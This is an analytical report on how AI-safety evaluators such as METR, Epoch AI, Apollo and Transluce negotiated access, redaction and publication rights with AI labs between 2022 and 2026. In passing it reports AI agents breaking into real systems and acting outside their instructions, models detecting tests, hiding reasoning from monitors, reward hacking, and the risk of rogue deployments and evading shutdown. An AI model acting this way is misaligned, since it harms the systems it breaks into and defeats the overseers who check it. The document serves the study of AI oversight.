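| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
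| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, although one passage of the report lists its grade as a C+. Small changes in score between editions mean little, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative, though it partly reflects how much each company publishes. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure.

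The experts decide how much weight each indicator gets, so they can concentrate on what they think matters most, but a company can't work out how much a given improvement would raise its grade. Companies had a clearer target under the Sullivan grades, though some gamed it. The institute does give each company specific advice. For instance, it advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

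Two of the indicators reward cooperation with the institute as well as safety. One rewards companies for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject the ban and still run careful tests. With 37 indicators, these two probably don't change the grades much, but a company with a bad grade could easily use them as an excuse to dismiss it.

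### Whether the grades changed anything

The clearest effect of the Index is on companies' willingness to answer its questions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) completed the survey, according to the responses published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also completed it that winter, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Meta took part in 2026, but xAI stopped, so the total stayed at five. The published answers included details that some companies had not released elsewhere. But completing a survey is a small concession, and xAI evidently saw no need to keep making it.

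Whistleblowing policies are better evidence of a change in practice. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with a public policy. The Index noted that OpenAI had published it only after reporters exposed the company's non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic told the institute that autumn that its own policy was not public, but by late January 2026 it had released one covering breaches of its safety framework.

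The Index may have encouraged Anthropic, but others were asking for the same thing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, had organised a campaign with more than 35 signatories calling on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. California had also passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither the timing nor Anthropic's known statements show which of these mattered most.

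OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the group had assessed the old version, partly with data from the Index, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. The new policy at least partly addresses eight of them. It makes AI safety a separate category of complaint and commits OpenAI to acknowledging reports within two business days. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI's detailed advice may have improved the new policy, and it probably gave OpenAI more information about what to change than a letter grade could.

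Companies have moved in the opposite direction on their most demanding commitments. The July 2026 Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had replaced it. Anthropic's safety framework still received the highest grade, a B-, because its competitors' frameworks were worse. Anthropic could therefore tell customers and recruits that it ranked first, even though it was doing less than it had once promised.

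Gains in disclosure may not last. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, another public rating, scores developers out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall.

The Sullivan grades put more pressure on companies than the AI Safety Index does, because some pension funds had to sell their shares in companies that failed. No rule requires anyone to act on the Index's grades, so a company that gets an F loses only the customers, recruits and investors who choose to avoid it. A job board could adopt such a rule by listing only companies above a certain grade, but 80,000 Hours would then have to drop some of the security and safety jobs it most wants people to take.

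## How METR and Epoch AI bargained with labs, 2022 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute can grade an AI lab from public documents, even if the lab ignores its survey. METR depends on the labs much more, because it tests unreleased models and reviews the labs' private documents. Between 2022 and 2026, labs showed METR more material and gave it more freedom to publish, although progress was uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, had a different problem because OpenAI paid it to produce a mathematics test and Epoch agreed to keep OpenAI's role secret for a time.

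### Early access on the labs' terms

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Starting in 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves, acquire money and computing power, and evade shutdown. The team concluded that the models could not yet do so reliably. When OpenAI described the tests in March 2023, it acknowledged that the team had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

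ARC Evals announced its new name, METR, in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. That statement gave labs less reason to present METR's involvement as an endorsement.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, according to its website, though it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. An evaluator with this kind of funding could lose a lab's cooperation and still pay its staff, so its threat to walk away would be believable.

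In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of conditions that had to hold for the test results to be informative, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this and said it had not given any company this power over its other published reports. OpenAI could therefore redact whatever it considered sensitive, and readers could not judge whether anything it removed mattered.

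### Anthropic asks for a verdict on its redactions

Later that month, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR saw the report both with and without Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR was to consider:

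1. what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much;
2. whether Anthropic's public reasons for removing it were sound;
3. whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
4. whether anything Anthropic removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The fourth criterion probably protects readers most, because a company can have a good commercial reason to remove a passage that would also change a reader's mind about the risk.

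METR found the redactions reasonable. The only material ones concerned how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

The review also led Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained the models. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Between an earlier version of METR's review and the final one, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine.

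METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, in case the company had misrepresented something, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes to it.

### The same test in March 2026

METR applied the four criteria again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the labels were mostly fair, but noted that one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat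 without telling the public much about risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR could not reveal a hidden passage, but it could now say so if a company had wrongly labeled an embarrassing admission a trade secret. It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR only in private messages. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and some of Anthropic's answers persuaded it to drop or soften a criticism. Readers could see that this had happened, but they often could not see what Anthropic had said.

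Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto it. A veto would have been awkward for Anthropic, because it had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. In the end, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

Anthropic also revised its report after seeing METR's first review, and the revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. If METR had reviewed only the improved text, readers would not have known what was wrong with the original. METR therefore published both reviews and recommended the earlier one (METR, 2026).

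METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It objected to some of the evidence, including a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

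In May METR (2026) was harsher about another report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted it because its own tests supported it and because there was no public report of the model automating a key field.

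### Four companies and a silent exit

In these reviews, Anthropic made the argument and METR criticised it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and made its own argument. It assessed whether AI agents working inside those companies between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment".

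Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR called the access unprecedented. The assessment was not tied to a product launch. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, and testing a model only just before release misses the months when staff are already using it.

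In return, METR could offer labs confidentiality. Its *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased model by a codename. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring and negotiating the pilot.

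The work went in this order:

1. METR tested the models, studied the companies' information and wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it approved any, it could leave the project silently.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

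None of the four companies had an approval right, so none could stop METR from publishing its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. This was an improvement on the GPT-5 evaluation. METR added that the agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them, but it expected this to change substantially within months.

METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A simple example shows why the exit might have been needed. Suppose a lab thinks there is a one in four chance that METR will find something damaging. Publishing that finding would do the lab 20 units of harm, while an acceptable report would add 4 units of credibility. Without the exit, the lab expects to gain 3 and lose 5, so it refuses to take part. The silent exit removes the expected loss, so the lab joins.

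Under the same arrangement, the public would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after reading an alarming private report. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR might be able to get better terms next time, such as the right to announce that a company has left. In the example, if the announcement were worth −8 to the company, joining would still be worth 1 on average (3 minus a quarter of 8). A company would then have a reason to stay even after a fairly bad private report, and the public would learn of any departure. Whether labs would accept this depends on how damaging they think the announcement would be.

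### What METR admitted about keeping good relations

METR was unusually frank about how its wish to stay on good terms with the companies had affected the report. It had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies therefore removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text.

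METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. It gave this as an example of how its relationships with companies had affected its work. That suggests it might have kept flattering claims of the same quality, although a careful writer would leave out weak and irrelevant claims of either kind.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and this may have been a greater loss to the public. American companies in South Africa cared about their Sullivan grades partly because investors could use them to compare companies. A customer or job candidate who reads that four companies plausibly have a problem cannot tell which of them is handling it worst. But a lab that expected to rank last would have had a strong reason to leave silently.

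One reader replied that METR was describing the limits of voluntary evaluation, in which the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR said it stood by its conclusions, and its willingness to publish the main finding suggests that it softened the details more than the substance. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, because the evidence that would settle it is in the companies' redactions and private reports.

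### A harsher verdict in October

Five months later, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were much less reassuring about Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

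They also said that examples missing from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is much more useful than METR's conclusion in March that the redactions did not matter much, because readers who cannot see the examples still learn that the missing material makes Anthropic look worse.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, but changed none of their conclusions. The review is therefore evidence against the claim that an evaluator who depends on a lab will always flatter it. It was also fairly light, and the three reviewers based it only on Anthropic's internal report. They had begun it before Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access, and expected different terms in future.

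METR's rights varied between projects rather than improving steadily. In September 2026, four months after publishing a report that no company could block, METR let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, as METR (2026) disclosed. METR approved the final text, which Anthropic included in the model's system card, the safety document published with it.

| METR's work | What the lab could do before publication | What happened |
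|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | approve or reject the report | OpenAI approved it |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | check the review under a nondisclosure agreement | no changes |
| Second sabotage review, March 2026 | redact or veto | METR rephrased one minor criticism |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | withhold its own private information or leave silently | companies removed some details |
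| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment claims, October 2026 | redact or veto | no redactions, minor wording changes |

In March METR said it wanted to move away from general vetoes, but Anthropic still had one in October. By November METR staff were working inside Anthropic, and METR could at least disclose in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

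### Little time for each model

Publication rights are less useful if evaluators don't have time to find anything. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still short of time.

Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version less than two weeks before the model's release in February 2026. In Apollo's tests, the model's output often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and a model may behave better when it can detect a test. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, so it gave no formal assessment.

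METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June was also brief. METR (2026) used what it called a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to establish a limit. Relying partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

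Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was much more than METR could have collected itself in two weeks, but it had to trust the company for most of it.

Labs are only partly to blame for this. METR said it would need to develop harder tasks to measure the limits of a model like Mythos 5, and a longer test with tasks that were too easy would not have helped much. Models also came out quickly. METR, with a staff of about 35, published evaluations of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in the 15 weeks from 9 June to 22 September. An evaluator this busy might do better to ask for earlier access to fewer models than for a few more days with each.

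Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies do not make structured, standard claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, extra time would not solve these problems. If she is right, evaluators should ask labs to publish more of their evidence as well as show it to a few approved outsiders.

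### Epoch AI's secret customer

Epoch AI made a weaker bargain. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that could each take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them, and the best AI models solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

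OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems in the main set, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Its contract with Epoch barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and Epoch had not systematically told the mathematicians that a lab was paying for the work. In January 2025 a contractor complained about the secrecy on LessWrong. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, then reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have access that other labs lacked. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

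Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Even without training on a test, a lab that owns it can use it to choose between versions of a model, and the chosen version's score may then overstate its ability.

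Epoch could probably have won the right to disclose OpenAI's role if it had insisted at the start. OpenAI wanted a difficult test by respected mathematicians, which it could not easily have bought elsewhere, and disclosure would have done it little harm. In the bargaining model, V was high and C was low. Epoch's position became much weaker once it had delivered the problems, because it could not take them back. The mathematicians had some leverage too, because they could have refused to write problems until Epoch named its customer, but most of them did not know it had one.

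Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would have access. It also set aside about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI later paid for Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems. This time Epoch disclosed the funding and withheld 20 of the problems from OpenAI.

Epoch holds some problems back from OpenAI so that it can check whether OpenAI's access to the others has distorted a score. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI has, the score is probably distorted. In January 2026 Epoch reported the reverse for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved a larger share of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never seen than of those it had. Earlier, in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent, well below the 25 per cent OpenAI had announced. The gap shows why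 customers benefit when someone other than the lab runs the test, but it does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and used less computing power.

Epoch let OpenAI pay for FrontierMath and kept quiet about it, so contributors and readers could not judge the conflict of interest for themselves. The foundations behind Social Science One avoided this problem by paying for the research themselves. Defenders of the original deal can say that somebody had to pay the mathematicians, and that FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI. That justifies taking the money, but Epoch should still have disclosed it.

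### Bargaining or the labs' own needs

METR may have won its better terms by bargaining. It had scarce expertise, money from other sources and a lawyer to negotiate for it. It also asked for specific terms and got some of them. In January 2025 it argued that outsiders should examine models before release, and a year later four companies let it study their internal models. OpenAI had been able to block the GPT-5 report, but no company could block the Frontier Risk Report.

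But METR does not seem to have refused work, or publicly threatened to, in order to get these terms. It also kept accepting terms it disliked, such as Anthropic's veto in October. The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR knows Anthropic can remove it if it doesn't "play nice". Gyges also counts METR's free use of models, which it might otherwise have to buy, as a financial tie. On this view, METR has little bargaining power, and its gains depend on what labs choose to offer.

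Several of the gains began with the labs. Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions in 2025. An Anthropic employee also started a project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. Anthropic said it works with evaluators because more powerful models need stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

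Reviews also help labs find their own mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling material to share with METR in August when it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

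The labs' needs seem to explain most of the timing. The broadest offers of access came in the autumn of 2026, after a series of accidents with AI agents made it harder for labs to vouch for themselves. Bargaining better explains the details, such as the right to disclose redactions, which a lab would have had little reason to suggest if it only wanted a favourable outside opinion. Anthropic's 2025 invitation is an exception, since Anthropic offered METR a say on redactions when it could have decided them alone.

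The two explanations also overlap. When a lab needs a credible reviewer, V goes up and METR could demand more. METR has not tested how much more, but it could by refusing the next review that comes with a veto. The labs would probably drop the veto, because Anthropic has not used its own in any published review and would lose little by giving it up. Nothing METR has won so far shows that it could get a lab to delay a model.

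METR also helped to create the need for its own work. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which labs promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic adopted such a policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first such report that METR reviewed, describes itself as practice for obligations the policy might later impose. METR could not force Anthropic to write the report, but it had helped to popularise the kind of policy that gave Anthropic a reason to write it.

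## The terms for evaluators embedded in labs, September to December 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, METR mostly examined labs from outside, one review at a time. Then the heads of several labs promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR came close to that promise. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators fell well short of it, and two of those evaluators said so.

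### The September pledges

The pledges followed a run of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that from late August, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two.

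In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on labs to pace frontier AI development, and committed his company to stronger outside assessment. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside evaluators in labs.

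Apollo Research argued that month that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere staff use a model. An outsider can't learn that by questioning the finished model.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made a weaker promise when they joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which a company could honour by hiring an outside auditor or evaluator for a short, narrow review. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's vow. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hoped the pilots would lead to it.

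OpenAI had begun setting its own terms on 22 September, when it published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely delay publishing software flaws for this reason, because attackers can exploit unfixed ones. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is about the company's conduct. If OpenAI had left a group of agents unmonitored for months, a few weeks' notice would let it announce the fix before the public learned of the lapse, or at the same time.

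### What the Forum's letter and AEF-1 ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, before either lab had announced an agreement. Its five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, retaliation and access. Several of the details turned out to matter in the negotiations:

- A lab may not own or govern its evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab.
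- Evaluators should be able to speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board.
- Companies should have only a limited time to request redactions, and should request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Access should include the same physical spaces and tools that senior risk staff use, and candid one-to-one conversations with employees.
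- Protection from retaliation should cover lawsuits as well as loss of funding.

The letter sets no minimum duration or team size, so a company could in principle satisfy it by embedding two people for a month. It also presents embedding as an addition to public disclosure and wider access for other researchers.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's more formal attempt to write such terms down, sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations, whether or not the evaluators work inside the company. Early uses listed by the Forum are METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio's working principles and a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Transluce also plans to use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Describing conditions this way is useful even when a lab refuses some of the standard's terms,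 because readers can see which ones are missing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

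Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only report, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors and its regulator can order it to change its practices.

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six has four months to assess four claims:

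1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

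METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trying tasks and being rewarded for good results. METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read transcripts of its attempts and examine the records of OpenAI's monitors. Within those bounds, it sets its own priorities and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

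Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will use its software to monitor and debug training at OpenAI. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the Forum's letter with three of the agreements.

| | Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
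|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | no minimum | began in October 2026 | four months | six weeks |
| Staff | no minimum | six | six | number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Systems | same as highly privileged employees | close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | selected models, training data and monitoring records | a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Talks with employees | candid and one-to-one | encouraged, as among colleagues | with pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | none listed |
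| Redaction | a time-limited process, for a few protected interests | narrow categories agreed in advance | confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | findings, evidence and terms of access | METR's own assessments, with no veto | two public reports | one public report, on released models only |

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

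Transluce has the clearest right of appeal. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings.

This may prove the most valuable term in any of the OpenAI agreements, because the committee can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plan to end non-profit control, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from the company. It considers the most important to be the directors' duty to think only of the mission when they decide about safety and security. An evaluator with alarming evidence can therefore take it to people who have the power to act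 on it and must legally ignore the cost to shareholders, though no evaluator has yet shown that this works.

### Conversations with employees

Evaluators can learn from documents and transcripts about the problems a company already knows to record, but employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to employees, and none had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

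Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious obstacle, because the employee with the most to reveal may be especially unwilling to let the company know about the meeting. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the shutdown, subject to redaction. If it doesn't have access to the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

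There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an evaluator who published office rumours would soon lose credibility. METR faced a version of the problem in 2025, when it wanted to check Anthropic's written answers with staff but managed only one interview. But OpenAI's version has the weakness of letting the company under assessment decide which testimony counts. A rule that let Apollo publish an account from two employees with first-hand knowledge would also screen out rumours, without giving OpenAI that choice.

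Employees also have to believe that they can speak candidly without being punished. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers by early October, a month before it announced the pilots. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion article, that the firings showed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. He supports whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is not neutral. If OpenAI had ordinary disciplinary grounds, the dismissals are poor evidence that it punishes dissent. They could still make a nervous employee less willing to talk to Apollo, since colleagues rarely know all the facts behind a firing.

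The Forum's letter asks labs not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't ask labs to protect employees who speak to evaluators. Those employees have to rely on their company's own policy and on laws such as California's.

### The right to report a refusal

Evaluators did win the ability to report how a lab's refusals and restrictions affected their work. Transluce can request more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can likewise explain how the conditions it worked under limited what it could do and how redactions affected its conclusions.

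In the bargaining model, a threat to leave works only if the lab believes it. A right to report refusals avoids this problem, because Transluce would lose very little by adding a paragraph to a report it is already writing. Suppose giving Transluce an extra set of training records would do OpenAI 2 units of harm, in staff time and security risk, and a published refusal would do 3, in embarrassment. OpenAI should hand over the records. If they would reveal a trade secret worth 10, it should refuse and accept the embarrassment. The right therefore helps most with modest requests, and its value depends on whether journalists, customers or legislators read the reports. If every report ends with a long list of refusals, readers may stop noticing them.

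Transluce gave up more on publication. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it from publishing results about such models. Apollo and METR had both argued that some of the worst risks arise inside a company before release, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models most relevant to those risks. In this respect the terms are worse than those of METR's Frontier Risk Report six months earlier, which covered internal models.

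OpenAI can defend the restriction. A detailed account of an unreleased model shows competitors what is coming, and the board committee will still see everything. OpenAI might have addressed both secrecy and public disclosure by letting Transluce publish the results once the model was released, or after a fixed period.

Transluce also let OpenAI approve its embedded staff, whom OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those grounds are sensible, but a lab could use any of them to keep out a researcher with a record of unfavorable findings. Transluce could reduce that risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected on each ground.

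### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November

METR published its first major assessment under the new access on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. If models help to build their successors, a lab could develop them faster than anyone can check their safety. On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, saying that the report had understated the acceleration.

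The main assessment is a good test of how much the public gains from an evaluator's deep access. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or the text described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

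Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions. If its researchers have found ways to make AI speed up AI research, publishing the details would help every competitor do the same, which people worried about the pace of development want to avoid. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. METR's readers have to take much of the argument on trust. This is harder than in most cases because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

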